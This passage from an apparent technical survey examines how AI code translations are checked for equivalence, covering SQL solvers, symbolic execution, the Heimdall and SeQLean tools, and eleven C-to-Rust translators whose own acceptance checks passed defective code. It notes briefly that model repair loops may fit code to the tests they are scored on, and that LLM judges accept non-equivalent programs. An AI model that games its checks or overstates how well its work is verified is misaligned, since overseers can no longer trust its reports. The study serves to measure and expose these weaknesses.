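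*Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration* describes a later method from American Express, tested on a program of 33,429 lines. To reach a branch, the system first finds values that trigger it within one section. It then works backwards through the sections that lead there until it reaches the start of the program. A test counts only if a complete run from the start reaches the branch.

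The team generated 849 tests, which reached 78.1% of the branches. The first 50 reached 47.8%, while the last 449 added only about ten percentage points. Comparing the two versions exposed 61 defects in the Java code, which the team fixed. Running all the tests on both versions takes about 12 minutes, so developers can repeat them after every change.

### Databases and other side effects

A program's main result is often a change to a database. Testers have to restore the data before each run, or the first program's changes will affect the second. Restoring the data too often can hide errors that appear only after two operations. For example, a test of the meter-reading system described earlier has to synchronise a device twice before testers restore the data.

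Stand-ins for the systems a program calls make tests repeatable, but they give both programs the same preset responses. If the translated program requests the wrong customer's record, a stand-in that ignores the contents of the request may still return the right one. The Locksmith Loop also uses PostgreSQL in place of the company's own databases. Since both versions then run on PostgreSQL, comparing them can't reveal a query that depended on the old database's behaviour.

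In the test of the 33,429-line program, the team compared the sequence of external operations but left out the contents of 36,362 writes and the details of 44,993 calls. If the Java had saved 46.30 instead of 46.29, it could have passed unless the amount also appeared in something they compared. They also kept only tests in which the COBOL finished successfully, so they didn't compare how the two versions handle failures.

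### Choosing a tolerance

Digital's testers printed only a few digits of each floating-point number to allow for rounding. This method is simple, but numbers that are almost equal can still print differently. With three digits, 1.2349 prints as 1.23 and 1.2351 prints as 1.24.

Kaizen uses each program's own tolerance where it has one, and otherwise combines the differences into one number. The choice of formula matters:

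| Difference between the outputs | Sum of all differences | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| A million numbers, each off by 0.000000001 | 0.001 | 0.000000001 |
| One number off by 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The first row looks like ordinary rounding, while the second could be a real error. Both rows have the same sum, but the largest difference distinguishes them. However, a test that checks only the largest difference may miss many small errors in the same direction, which can matter if the program later adds the numbers.

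### When the original can't run

Some old programs need a mainframe or a compiler that the testers can't use. Both American Express studies ran the COBOL on ordinary computers, which can hide differences such as the mainframe's sort order.

Testers can also record the original program's behavior while it is still available. Syzygy runs the C program and records what each function receives and returns, then uses these records to test the Rust functions one by one. Testing each function separately also helps locate errors. Without the function tests, the translated Zopfli compiled but crashed on the input "Hello, World". Mistral's harness similarly saved values from the Fortran simulator. Once the old system is gone, though, testers can only replay the recorded inputs, because they can no longer run it to get the correct output for a new one.

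If there are no recordings either, metamorphic tests can still check the translation against itself. In a program that adds up payments, doubling every payment should double the total. Checking this would expose some errors, such as a total that overflows. But if the translation leaves out all the payments from one office, the total still doubles and the test passes.

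## When can equivalence be proved?

A test covers only the inputs that someone runs. Equivalence checking uses logic to prove that the original and its translation agree on every permitted input, or to find an input on which they differ. No method can do this for every pair of programs. If a tool could, it could also tell whether any program P eventually stops, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. The tool would only have to compare a program that just prints 1 with one that runs P with its output switched off and then prints 1. The two are equivalent exactly when P stops.

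SQL queries normally stop, but their equivalence is also undecidable in general, as Emani and colleagues note. Databases can be of any size, so a computer looking for one on which two queries differ would have to try larger and larger databases. It would eventually find one if it exists. If none exists, the search never ends, and no algorithm can always tell which case applies.

Checkers get around this limit in several ways, often in combination. They can restrict the language to queries that only join tables and pick out rows with matching values, because an algorithm can always decide whether two such queries are equivalent. This problem is NP-complete if duplicates don't matter, according to *Verifying SQL Queries using Theories of Tables and Relations* (2024), so the time may grow very quickly with the length of the query, but most queries are short. Checkers can also test only inputs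 up to a certain size, which is called bounded checking.

Translation validation checks one translation at a time. The proof for Leroy's CompCert compiler, by contrast, covers every program that the compiler accepts. Nobody has a theorem like that for a language model, but a checker can try to prove that each translation is equivalent to its source, and return "unknown" when it fails. The guarantee comes from the checker, so it doesn't depend on the translator being reliable.

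### Searching every small table

These two queries both look for values in table R that don't occur in table S:

```sql
SELECT a FROM R WHERE a NOT IN (SELECT b FROM S);
SELECT a FROM R WHERE NOT EXISTS (SELECT * FROM S WHERE S.b = R.a);
```

A translator might easily replace one with the other. To compare them, a bounded checker can start with at most one row in each table and leave the contents open:

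| Table | Row is present | Cell is NULL | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | p | m | x |
| S | q | n | y |

Here p, q, m and n are each true or false, and x and y are numbers. Under SQL's three-valued logic, the two queries become:

```text
first query returns R's row:   p and (not q or (not m and not n and x ≠ y))
second query returns R's row:  p and not (q and not m and not n and x = y)
```

If S has a row, the first query returns R's row only if the two values are known and different, while the second returns it unless they are known and equal. The checker asserts that exactly one of these formulas is true and passes the assertion to an SMT solver, which searches for values that satisfy it. One solution is R = {1} and S = {NULL}. Comparing 1 with NULL gives unknown, so the first query returns no rows. The second query returns 1 because its inner query finds no match.

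If both columns are declared NOT NULL, the checker adds the condition that m and n are false, and the assertion has no solution. This proves that the queries agree on every pair of tables with at most one row each. They also agree on larger tables, but this check doesn't prove that.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built *VeriEQL*, a checker that works this way for much more of SQL. It follows the unknown rows through each join, filter and grouping, and adds the tables' keys and other constraints to the formula. Klopfenstein and colleagues use an extension of it to search for wrong text-to-SQL queries.

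Small tables expose a surprising number of errors. When An and Rigger ran VeriEQL with one row per table, it found 45% fewer exposing databases for one set of queries than with two rows. A third row made it 13.6 times slower on another set and added little. But some differences need more rows. Gadgil, Gupta and Nair (2026), in *SeQLean*, give this example:

```sql
SELECT g FROM t GROUP BY g HAVING COUNT(*) >= 3;
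```

The query returns each group with at least three rows. With a limit of two rows, a bounded checker correctly reports that the query is equivalent to one that never returns anything. With a limit of three, it reports a difference. Real queries can have much higher thresholds. Another of their examples lists weather stations with more than 150 rainy days in a year, and a formula with that many unknown rows in several tables is far too large for a solver.

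### What the SQL checkers cover

Four of the best-known SQL checkers make different compromises between the size of the tables and the range of SQL they can handle:

| Checker | "Equivalent" applies to | Method | Gaps include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosette | Tables up to a chosen size | Solves a formula for small tables | NULL, foreign keys |
| VeriEQL | Tables up to a chosen size | Solves a formula for small tables | Text functions, variance |
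| SQLSolver | Tables of any size | Converts queries to arithmetic with unlimited sums | Products of two unknowns |
| QED | Tables of any size | Rewrites both queries into a standard form | The arithmetic inside `AVG` and similar functions, foreign keys |

All four checkers count duplicate rows, so they can detect a missing `DISTINCT`. VeriEQL applies three-valued logic to every operator it supports, and it compares row order when a query sorts its results. Earlier checkers rarely supported sorting, according to He and colleagues, and QED's evaluation lists ordered results among the reasons QED fails.

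VeriEQL settled 77% of 24,455 query pairs, either by proving them equivalent up to its size limit or by finding a difference. The best earlier bounded checker settled less than 2%. Most of the pairs came from LeetCode, a programming exercise website, and over 95% depended on keys or other constraints that earlier checkers mostly couldn't handle.

The success rate depends heavily on the queries, though. In An and Rigger's tests, VeriEQL could not process at least 95% of the queries written for SQL Server. They also compared it with SQLWitness, their own tool, which runs queries on generated data. They looked at 1,111 pairs of SQLite queries that at least one of three tools had shown to differ, and grouped them by what caused the difference:

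| Cause of the difference | Pairs | VeriEQL finds it | SQLWitness finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `DISTINCT` | 108 | 89% | 92% |
| Totals, averages and counts | 194 | 60% | 90% |
| NULL handling | 180 | 49% | 97% |
| Text | 51 | 14% | 88% |
| Type conversion | 17 | 12% | 82% |

VeriEQL does worst on text and type conversion, where database systems often behave differently. It sometimes reports that it can't process a query, which is harmless, but it also wrongly reported that the conditions `name = 'a'` and `name = 'a' OR name2 = 'b'` were equivalent. An and Rigger recommend that such tools return "unknown" instead. A user can check a reported difference by running both queries on the database that the tool provides, but the tool provides no database for checking a report of equivalence.

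### One set of rules for two databases

Each of the four checkers applies a single set of rules for what SQL means to both queries, even when the queries are in different dialects. That suits their original purpose, which was mainly to compare queries for the same system, but it makes them unreliable for migration.

If a translator leaves a query unchanged, the checker produces the same formula twice, and no database can make a formula differ from itself. The query for the best two players therefore passes, although MySQL and PostgreSQL return different players. A checker with one set of rules can also reject a correct translation. VeriEQL always sorts NULL as the smallest value, as MySQL does. PostgreSQL sorts the `payments` table by descending amount as 2, 3, 1. Applying VeriEQL's rules to two possible MySQL translations gives:

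| MySQL translation | Order in MySQL | Correct? | Verdict under VeriEQL's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query unchanged | 3, 1, 2 | no | equivalent |
| Extra sort key that puts NULLs first | 2, 3, 1 | yes | not equivalent |

An and Rigger describe a similar problem with averages. For employees aged 20 and 21, `AVG(age)` is 20 in SQL Server and 20.5 in SQLite, PostgreSQL and MySQL. `SUM(age) / COUNT(age)` is 20.5 in MySQL but 20 in the other three. VeriEQL reports that the two expressions are equivalent, which is true in MySQL and SQL Server and false in SQLite and PostgreSQL.

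The method itself could handle two dialects if a checker gave both queries the same unknown tables but applied PostgreSQL's rules to one and MySQL's to the other. In the sorting example, NULL would be the largest value in one formula and the smallest in the other, and a solver would quickly find the difference. The hard part is writing down each system's rules and keeping them up to date. The two databases may also hold different data, since Oracle Database turns every empty string into NULL.

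SQLWitness avoids the problem by running each query on its own database system. It fills the tables with a few values likely to expose differences. For whole numbers, these are 0, 1 and NULL, plus any constants in the queries and the integers on either side of them, so the condition `age >= 20` adds 19, 20 and 21. SQLWitness can show that two queries differ but can't prove that they are equivalent. For example, it can't distinguish sorting by `longitude` from sorting by `ABS(longitude)` because it never generates a negative number.

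SQLWitness takes 0.12 seconds per pair on average, and VeriEQL typically takes about 13 times as long. An and Rigger suggest running their tool first and then a solver on the pairs that remain. Emani and colleagues left solvers out of Horizon's repair loop because they considered them too slow. A second or two seems acceptable compared with the time a language model call takes, so the missing dialect rules are probably the bigger obstacle.

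### Following every path through a program

Solvers can also compare programs. Symbolic execution runs a program with a symbol, such as x, in place of the input. At each branch, it follows both sides and records the condition for each. In Blain's tax example, pairing each path through the COBOL with each path through the faulty Python gives four cases at the top bracket limit:

| COBOL path | Python path | Incomes that take both | Tax |
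|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 191,950 | x < 191,950 | below 191,950 | same |
| x ≤ 191,950 | x ≥ 191,950 | exactly 191,950 | 46,068 and 61,424 |
| x > 191,950 | x < 191,950 | none | – |
| x > 191,950 | x ≥ 191,950 | above 191,950 | same |

The solver combines the two conditions to find the one income that exposes the error, which random testing would be very unlikely to find. The drawback is the number of paths, since a program with 20 independent branches has over a million, and a loop can add a new path for every repetition.

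Bounded model checking turns the whole program into one formula, with each loop written out a fixed number of times. As with small tables, the result holds only up to that limit. If a translated factorial function overflows for an input of 13, a check that covers only 12 repetitions will miss the overflow.

Verified lifting can remove the limit on loops. Instead of comparing two programs directly, it looks for a short summary of what the source does and proves that the summary is right. Suppose the source adds up a list:

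```python
total = 0
for i in range(len(xs)):
    total = total + xs[i]
```

The summary is `total = sum(xs)`. To prove it, a prover needs an annotation called a loop invariant, a statement that is true before every repetition. Here it is that `total` equals the sum of the first i items. The prover checks three things:

1. The statement is true at the start, when i is 0 and the total is 0.
2. If it is true before a repetition, adding the next item keeps it true.
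3. When the loop has covered the whole list, the statement implies the summary.

These steps cover lists of every length. Finding the summary and the invariant takes some insight, but a bad guess only makes the proof fail. In 2024, Bhatia, Qiu and colleagues used a language model to make these guesses. According to Emani and colleagues, the model writes a Python version of the source with proof annotations, an automatic prover checks them, and the system then translates the Python into the target language.

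The last step can still introduce an error. If the target were SQL, the obvious translation of `sum` would be `SUM`, which returns NULL over no rows, whereas the Python code returns 0 for an empty list. A proof about the summary wouldn't expose this difference.

### Heimdall

*Heimdall* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive use of proofs on AI translations in this area. A language model translated eBPF programs from C to Rust. The Linux kernel runs these small programs for networking, monitoring and security. The Heimdall system proved 109 of 115 translations equivalent to their originals, under conditions described below. It proved equivalence for part of three others, and the last three were too large for it.

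These programs suit the method well. The kernel accepts a program only if it can establish that the program will finish, so the argument about programs that never stop doesn't apply. Most are also at most a few hundred lines long. C and Rust versions both compile to eBPF instructions, so Heimdall can compare the compiled programs under one set of rules. Using one set of rules is a flaw for SQL, where the two queries run on different systems, but it works here because both versions run on the same system.

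After the kernel and a set of safety rules have accepted the Rust, Heimdall executes both compiled programs symbolically. It asks the solver Z3 for an input on which the return values, the stored data or the reported events differ. If there is one, the model uses it to repair the translation. Dasu and colleagues compared this with coding agents that worked until they believed their translation was equivalent. These are the results for 51 programs:

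| Model | Agent alone: kernel accepts | Agent alone: equivalent | With Heimdall: equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 11 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39 | 10 | 49 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 36 | 8 | 44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 | 6 | 36 |

The middle column may understate how well the agents did. Across all the experiments, about a quarter of the equivalence failures came from keeping a value in a different kind of storage, which might not matter if no other program reads that value. All four models are also well behind the best models of late 2026. Still, acceptance by the kernel was clearly poor evidence of equivalence.

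In the right-hand column, as in DialectEvo's test, the same check guides the repairs and determines the score. But a proof covers all inputs, so the model could exploit only gaps in the checker or in the property it proves.

That property has two conditions. Heimdall requires the same behaviour only when every call to a kernel function succeeds, and it treats memory that the program never wrote to as zero. It has these conditions because the Rust version often fixes bugs in the C. A C program called `bashreadline`, which records the commands that people type, sent out 80 bytes even when the command was short, and the unused bytes contained leftover data, including kernel addresses that help attackers. The Rust version fills that space with zeros, which would count as an error under strict equivalence. But under the first condition, a translation could handle a failed call wrongly and still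 count as proven equivalent.

When the solver finds a difference, its result doesn't show whether the C or the Rust is wrong, so Heimdall uses a language model to judge. Heimdall found nine bugs in real programs this way, and developers have fixed eight of them. Dasu and colleagues also tried it on 34 programs, 16 of which contained a planted bug. It reported 13 of the bugs and raised no false alarms. In the other three programs, the Rust produced the same output as the faulty C, so the verdict of equivalence was correct. For example, one program sent out 32 bytes of data when only the first 16 were meant to be public, and its translation did the same.

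A faulty checker could approve anything, so Dasu and colleagues tested theirs in several ways:

- They ran 43 types of instruction on 200 random inputs each and compared the results with an independent eBPF interpreter. The results agreed, apart from a bug that turned out to be in the interpreter.
- They ran ten programs on 200 network packets each and compared the results with the Linux kernel itself. All of them agreed.
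- They compared 359 programs or parts of programs with themselves, and the checker found them all equivalent.
- They made 119 small changes to compiled programs, each of which altered the program's behaviour. The checker caught all 119.

The last test is mutation analysis, which only Heimdall uses among the 34 C-to-Rust translators in Hassnain's survey. The checker caught all 119 mutants, which by the 3/n rule for random tests suggests that it misses fewer than about 2.5% of single-instruction changes. But a language model's mistakes can be quite different from one altered instruction, and running more of these tests would not reveal errors that the two conditions exclude.

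### Proofs that a language model writes

In Heimdall, a language model writes the code and a solver does the proof. In SeQLean, which Gadgil and colleagues released in November 2026, a language model can write the proof. SeQLean converts two SQL queries into mathematical functions in Lean and first tries an automatic prover. If the prover fails, a language model gets up to five tries, using relevant theorems and the errors from earlier attempts, and Lean checks each one. The model can also propose a database on which the queries give different results, and Lean checks that too.

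| Test set | Pairs | Proved automatically | Proved by the model | Shown to differ automatically | Shown to differ by the model | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting rules from Calcite, a query optimiser | 397 | 110 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 285 |
| Examples from research papers | 64 | 26 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 22 |

The model added only three proofs, partly because the automatic prover is already good at these problems. When the model started from a weaker prover, it raised the number of proofs from 68 to 91 on the first set and from 9 to 27 on the second. The limits of five tries and about 12 minutes per pair were also tight. The proof search ran out of time on 128 pairs in the first set, so raising these limits might settle some of them.

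Of the 285 unresolved pairs from Calcite, 136 contain SQL that SeQLean can't convert to Lean, so better proofs alone would not resolve them. A person or an AI system would first have to extend the definition of SQL, and a mistake in that definition would affect every proof that uses it.

Where SeQLean works, it can prove equivalences that the other checkers can't. In one of Gadgil and colleagues' examples, a HAVING clause keeps only the groups in which the average of the squares, `AVG(x*x)`, is at least the square of the average, `AVG(x)*AVG(x)`.

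In exact arithmetic, every group satisfies the HAVING condition because a variance can't be negative, so the clause has no effect. SeQLean proves this for tables of any size using a theorem from Lean's library. VeriEQL could confirm it only for tables of up to three rows, and QED couldn't prove it.

SeQLean can also show which facts about the data a translation depends on. Suppose a translator replaces `SUM(total)` with `SUM(qty * price)`. Given a list of possible constraints, SeQLean reports that the two are equivalent only if `total = qty * price` in every row. It also provides a counterexample for when that constraint doesn't hold, a row with a total of 1 and a quantity and price of 0. A migration team can then query its own data to check whether the constraint holds.

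### What a proof takes for granted

Lean's check rules out mistakes in the reasoning, but the theorem is about a mathematical model of the queries. SeQLean represents floating-point columns as exact fractions. Suppose a group has three rows and x is 0.1 in each. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, `AVG(x*x)` is 0.010000000000000002 and `AVG(x)*AVG(x)` is 0.010000000000000004. A database that calculates this way would drop the group, although SeQLean has proved that the HAVING clause never removes a group.

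Gadgil and colleagues ran into a related problem when they tested SeQLean on the Calcite rules. SeQLean found 15 databases on which two queries seemed to differ, and Lean confirmed each one. But only four of the 397 query pairs really differ, and none of the 15 databases came from those four pairs. The researchers discarded all 15 and attribute them to flaws in how SeQLean represents the queries and to a search that ignored the tables' declared keys. They could recognise the mistake only because they already knew which pairs were equivalent.

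The stated property may also leave out something that matters. SeQLean treats a result as a set of rows, so it would find a query with `DISTINCT` equivalent to the same query without it. It rejects `LIMIT`, so it couldn't check the query for the two best players. It also ignores `ORDER BY`, so even if someone removed the `LIMIT`, sorting in the wrong direction wouldn't affect the proof.

Checkers usually replace code they can't analyse with simplified stand-ins called stubs. Heimdall has stubs for 56 kernel functions, and a wrong assumption in one would affect both versions equally. A stub can also hide the behaviour that needs checking. According to Hassnain, RustAssure, a translator that checks functions by symbolic execution, uses stubs for calls through function pointers. The libcsv library reports each field to the user's code through such a call, so RustAssure's check could not have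 detected the Rust version that confused missing fields with empty ones. A proof is also worthless if the checker never reaches the comparison, as happened with the translator Vert.

Testing the real software doesn't depend on these assumptions. Dasu and colleagues ran ten of their proven translations alongside the original C, 100 times each, and the recorded events matched every time, apart from fields such as timestamps that change on every run. A similar test of a SQL proof would run both queries on the actual source and target systems, with data that includes NULLs, ties and fractions.

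## How reliable are the checks that accept translations?

An AI translation system usually runs its own acceptance check, such as a test suite or a solver, to determine when a translation is finished. Its developers report the share of translations that pass as its success rate. If the check misses errors, that rate will be too high. Hassnain's survey covers 34 C-to-Rust systems, and only Heimdall's developers reported testing their check.

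In 25 of the 34 systems, the model repairs its Rust code after running it on some inputs. Developers reported results on held-out inputs, which the repairs had never used, for only six of these systems. For the other 19, a high score may be partly due to the model fitting its code to the test.

### Re-testing eleven translators

Eleven of the systems came with the original C and their own Rust in a form that Hassnain could re-test.

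The rule described earlier for excluding undefined behaviour relies partly on comparing how a program behaves at different optimisation levels, because automatic detectors can miss when a program reads memory it never set. The value left in that memory often changes with the optimisation level. Two cases still got past the rule, and Hassnain removed them by hand.

Hassnain grouped the differences by cause and counted 160 defects in 126 translations. Of these, 93 cause wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs, and most of the others appear only on malformed or extreme input.

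The systems' own checks accepted 86 of the 126 defective translations, including 56 that contained an outright error. For 81 of the 86, the released check never compared the original program and its translation on an input that would expose the defect.

| System | Its own check | Translations tested | Defective | Defective but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vert | Random tests and a model checker | 305 | 48 | 48 |
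| ACTOR | Hidden tests | 149 | 36 | 26 |
| SACTOR | Whole-program tests | 34 | 5 | 5 |
| C2SaferRust | Whole-program tests | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| His2Trans | Library tests | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| RustMap | Tests and a comparison of logs | 94 | 14 | 1 |
| AdaTrans | Example tests, then fuzzing | 100 | 9 | 1 |
| Flourine | Fuzzing | 286 | 6 | 0 |

RustMap has no recorded verdict for its other 13 defective programs. The three remaining systems, including Syzygy, each released one defective translation with no recorded verdict.

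### A comparison that never happens

*VERT* (Yang, Takashima and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that translates a program into Rust in two ways and compares the results. A rule-based converter produces the first version by way of WebAssembly, a low-level format that most languages can compile to. This version is almost unreadable but should behave like the source, so the tool uses it as the reference. A language model writes the second, readable version. The tool compares the two on random inputs and then with Kani, a bounded model checker. With Claude 2, this process raised the share of programs that passed the bounded check from 1% to 42%.

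One of the accepted functions should return the nth hexagonal number, n(2n − 1). The model's Rust adds up the first n odd numbers, which gives n²:

| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 1 | 6 | 15 | 276 |
| Rust | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 144 |

According to Hassnain, the released Kani check works like this:

1. It runs the model's Rust on the fixed value 12.
2. It chooses an input for the reference version, which can only be 0 or 1.
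3. A later line asserts that the two results are equal, but no run ever gets that far.

Kani reports success because it finds no run in which the assertion fails, but the pass is vacuous. None of the 90 Kani passes in Vert's records reaches the comparison, and 21 of them are for defective functions.

If the check had reached the comparison, it would have compared 144 with 0 or 1 and rejected the function. It would also have rejected a correct translation, which returns 276 for an input of 12. To expose the error, the check would have needed to give both versions the same input and to allow inputs larger than 1, because n² and n(2n − 1) are equal when n is 0 or 1.

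The random tests had a different problem, which is that the released command only replays saved inputs, and 504 of the 506 programs have none. Hassnain instead generated new inputs for 30 seconds per function. This produced failure reports for 24 of 36 defective integer functions, but only six of the reports showed a real difference on an input where the C was well defined. Vert's records don't show how Yang and colleagues ran the tests, so the team may have used more inputs than the released command does.

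### Comparing only part of the output

SACTOR runs tests of the whole program with the translated Rust in place of the C. In one of its translations, a program called Holdem-Odds, a function returns true for every card. The check accepted it in three steps:

1. The test found the wrong result and printed a failure message.
2. The test then ended with exit code 0, which normally means success.
3. SACTOR read only the exit code and recorded a pass.

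A person reading the printed output would have seen the failure. Hassnain found two similar cases. C2SaferRust's version of `head`, which prints the start of a file, loses 4,095 bytes of the file in its own acceptance test. The test sends the output to `/dev/full`, a special file that refuses all data, and compares only the exit code and error message.

In the other case, RustMap's version of the compression program `bzip2` puts 5,000 zero bytes at the start of every file it produces, so the ordinary `bzip2` can't open them. The translation passed because RustMap's check first ran a recovery tool meant for damaged files, then compared the salvaged data, which matched.

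### Tests that never call the faulty function

*His2Trans* (2026) reports that its translations passed 100% of the tests on eight open-source C projects. Hassnain ran the tests again and also got 100%, but found six defects in two of the libraries.

In one library, the function `buffer_append_n` adds the first n characters of a text to a buffer. Given "hello" and the number 1, the original C code adds "h", but the Rust translation ignores the number and adds "hello". His2Trans tests this library with 14 tests of its own instead of the project's tests, and none of the 14 calls `buffer_append_n`. The project's test of the function fails on the released Rust code.

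Researchers knew about this kind of problem before most of these translators existed. As Hassnain notes, the 2023 study EvalPlus showed that weak tests make code written by language models look more correct than it is.

### Checks that did work

Flourine's check caught six defective translations that were released anyway. *Towards Translating Real-World Code with LLMs* (Eniser, 2024) describes the check, a fuzzer for differential testing. Hassnain found the six files in Flourine's release, including the byte-packing function discussed earlier. In each case, the model's first attempt failed the check and a later one passed, but the release contains the first. The same mix-up affects 20 of the 286 files, so anyone who downloaded them and trusted the label would have received the wrong code.

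ACTOR's check also compared outputs correctly. Hassnain replayed 1,129 of ACTOR's recorded inputs, and they exposed defects only in translations that ACTOR had already rejected. The 26 defective translations that ACTOR accepted fail on other inputs. Fourteen differ from the original C only in how they read numbers, and nine crash on missing values or text that isn't valid UTF-8. ACTOR's score came from held-out inputs, so holding inputs out is not enough if they are all well-formed. AdaTrans, which also reported held-out results, accepted a program that crashes when n is 1, a value its fuzzer never tried.

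A check can also reject correct code. *RustAssure* (2025) reports that only 10 of 31 functions passed Flourine's fuzzing stage because the fuzzer itself crashed. RustAssure's symbolic check found 25 of the 31 equivalent to the C code. In a system that repairs whatever fails, a false rejection may lead the model to change code that was already right.

### Planting bugs to test a check

Mutation analysis, which Heimdall's developers used, measures the share of planted bugs that a check misses. Each altered program, or mutant, contains one small change, such as `2 * n + 1` instead of `2 * n - 1`. A single mutant could have revealed the problem in Vert, because a check that never reaches its comparison passes wrong programs as well as right ones.

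Hassnain used this method on the study's own tests, which caught very different shares of the planted bugs:

| Translations from | Planted bugs caught |
|---|---|
| PtrTrans | 91% |
| Flourine (integer functions) | 88% |
| Vert (integer functions) | at least 78% |
| AdaTrans | at least 75% |
| SACTOR | at most 63% |
| His2Trans | 53% |
| ACTOR | at least 42% |
| C2SaferRust | 20% |

The 160 defects are therefore probably an undercount. C2SaferRust's translations have many command-line options, and 619 of the undetected planted bugs were in code that the test inputs never ran.

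Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, behave the same as the original program. If a loop counts up from 0 in steps of one, changing its condition from `i < n` to `i != n` makes no difference as long as n isn't negative. No test can catch such a mutant, so it lowers the score unfairly. For C2SaferRust, Hassnain identified several hundred equivalent mutants. Leaving them out would raise the score from 20% to at most about 29%, which is still low.

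The study has other limits. All eleven translators are research prototypes, and the released files aren't always the ones behind the published scores. Several of the translators used older models, such as Claude 2 and GPT-4. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a faulty check would be no better at catching those that remain.

Hassnain also relied on Claude Code to help write the tests, label the defects and draft the paper. In the blind comparison of 12 cases mentioned earlier, Hassnain and the AI assistant disagreed about whether two should count. Hassnain wrote three of the exclusion rules after seeing the cases they covered. Another researcher might therefore get a somewhat different total from 160. The individual defects are easier to trust because each comes with an input that anyone can run through both programs.

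### Asking a language model to judge

If tests are incomplete and proofs are hard, it is tempting to ask a language model whether two programs are equivalent. Equivalent mutants provide a simple trial, since each differs from its original by one small change. Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, used 4,390 such pairs in Java and C. They asked some models for a yes or no, and trained smaller models on half of the pairs. The published scores for the other half imply these counts:

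| Language | Model | Equivalent mutants recognised | Non-equivalent mutants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | GPT-4 | 23 of 249 | 24 of 1,401 |
| Java | UniXCoder, trained on the task | 160 of 249 | 9 of 1,401 |
| C | GPT-4 | 23 of 453 | 2 of 91 |
| C | CodeT5+, trained on the task | 438 of 453 | 11 of 91 |

GPT-4 called 47 of the Java mutants equivalent and was wrong about 24 of them. In C it rejected nearly everything, which is safe but not very useful. CodeT5+ had a far better overall score but accepted 12% of the changes that altered the program's behavior, and that share matters more for an acceptance check. The trained models also had an advantage because their training and test pairs came from the same 37 programs.

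Shu and colleagues sorted 129 wrong verdicts, which seem to come mostly from the trained models, into six types:

| What the model missed | Cases |
|---|---|
| Details of the language, mainly that `++` and `--` change a variable | 37 |
| Comparisons that overlap, such as `>=` and `==` | 33 |
| Limits that earlier lines place on a variable | 32 |
| Two calculations that always give the same result | 19 |
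| Opposite comparisons, such as `>=` and `<` | 4 |
| Mirrored comparisons, such as `>=` and `<=` | 4 |

In one example, collision-avoidance code tests whether the vertical separation is at least a required minimum, while the mutant tests whether it is exactly the minimum. If the minimum is 600 and the separation is 800, the original condition is true and the mutant's is false. The model still classified the two programs as equivalent, possibly because they look similar. Since a translation is supposed to resemble its source, a judge with this weakness would be especially likely to accept wrong translations.

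GPT-4 is an old model, and it had to answer without reasoning first. Sun, Gheyi and Assunção (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, mostly tested o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. They paired solutions to programming-contest problems in C++, Java and Python. Among non-equivalent pairs written in the same language, o4-mini wrongly accepted 5.5% on the easiest problems and 33.3% on the hardest. When they asked about each of 900 pairs three times, the answer changed for 18% of them.

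Sun and colleagues also gave 81 pairs that o4-mini had repeatedly got wrong to two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. Both models got the same 19 right and failed on the same 24. The pairs were chosen because o4-mini had failed on them, so the results don't show how often the newer models are wrong in general.

An LLM that judges whether two SQL queries are equivalent can overlook NULL. Mang and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Discovery of Test Oracles for Database Management Systems Using LLMs*, look for bugs in database systems by running pairs of equivalent queries and reporting any difference in the results. When they let GPT-5 decide which pairs were equivalent, the first 20 bug reports were all false alarms. In one pair, the first query kept every row and the second kept rows where `c >= c OR c < c`. As in the `payments` example, the second query drops any row where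 `c` is NULL.

Mang and colleagues examined 20 pairs that GPT-5 had accepted as equivalent, and only one was not. But real bugs in these databases are so rare that GPT-5's few mistakes produced all the bug reports. Translation errors are much more common than database bugs, so the problem would be less extreme in a migration. Even so, if 5% of accepted translations were wrong, 1,000 accepted queries would include 50 errors. An automatic prover made no mistakes in a similar sample of 20 accepted pairs, but eight of the ten pairs it rejected were equivalent, compared with five of ten for GPT-5.

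A judge can also make translations worse. Emani and colleagues observed that model judges may cause "regression spirals" if they run during a migration. They give no details, but presumably a judge objects to something correct, the translating model changes it, and the next verdict prompts another harmful change. Horizon therefore uses the judge only after the migration, for guiding users and benchmarking. The judge gives a score from 1 to 5, which the team found more reliable than a yes or no.

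### Verdicts and proofs from current models

The strongest models now do much better, at least when they have to justify their answer. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 200 pairs of equivalent programs. Each model wrote a proof as a series of small claims, and software checked the claims and how they fit together. Across the five models, 56% of the proofs passed at first. After the models revised them using the software's feedback, 80% passed, and the two best models exceeded 97%.

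The study also shows why a correct verdict can be misleading. One pair consists of a program that draws the Mandelbrot set and a faster version of it. Opus 5.5 correctly said that they were equivalent, but in its explanation it wrongly claimed that two variables always have the same values in both programs at the start of the main loop. In one run, the first variable at that point is 0 in the original and 5 in the faster version. Opus later produced a proof that passed, in which a correct claim replaced the wrong one.

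Models also make mistakes when checking their own steps, accepting 27 of the 411 claims (6.6%) that a solver had refuted. All 200 pairs in the study are equivalent, so it doesn't measure how often these models would accept a wrong translation.

Success at such proofs depends heavily on the task. In *OEIS-Equiv* (2026), models had to prove in Lean that pairs of deliberately unusual programs were equivalent. No model managed more than three of the 200 proofs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had written a program for every task but proved none of the equivalences. Wang and colleagues' task was easier in one respect because their models could leave some claims for a solver to confirm.

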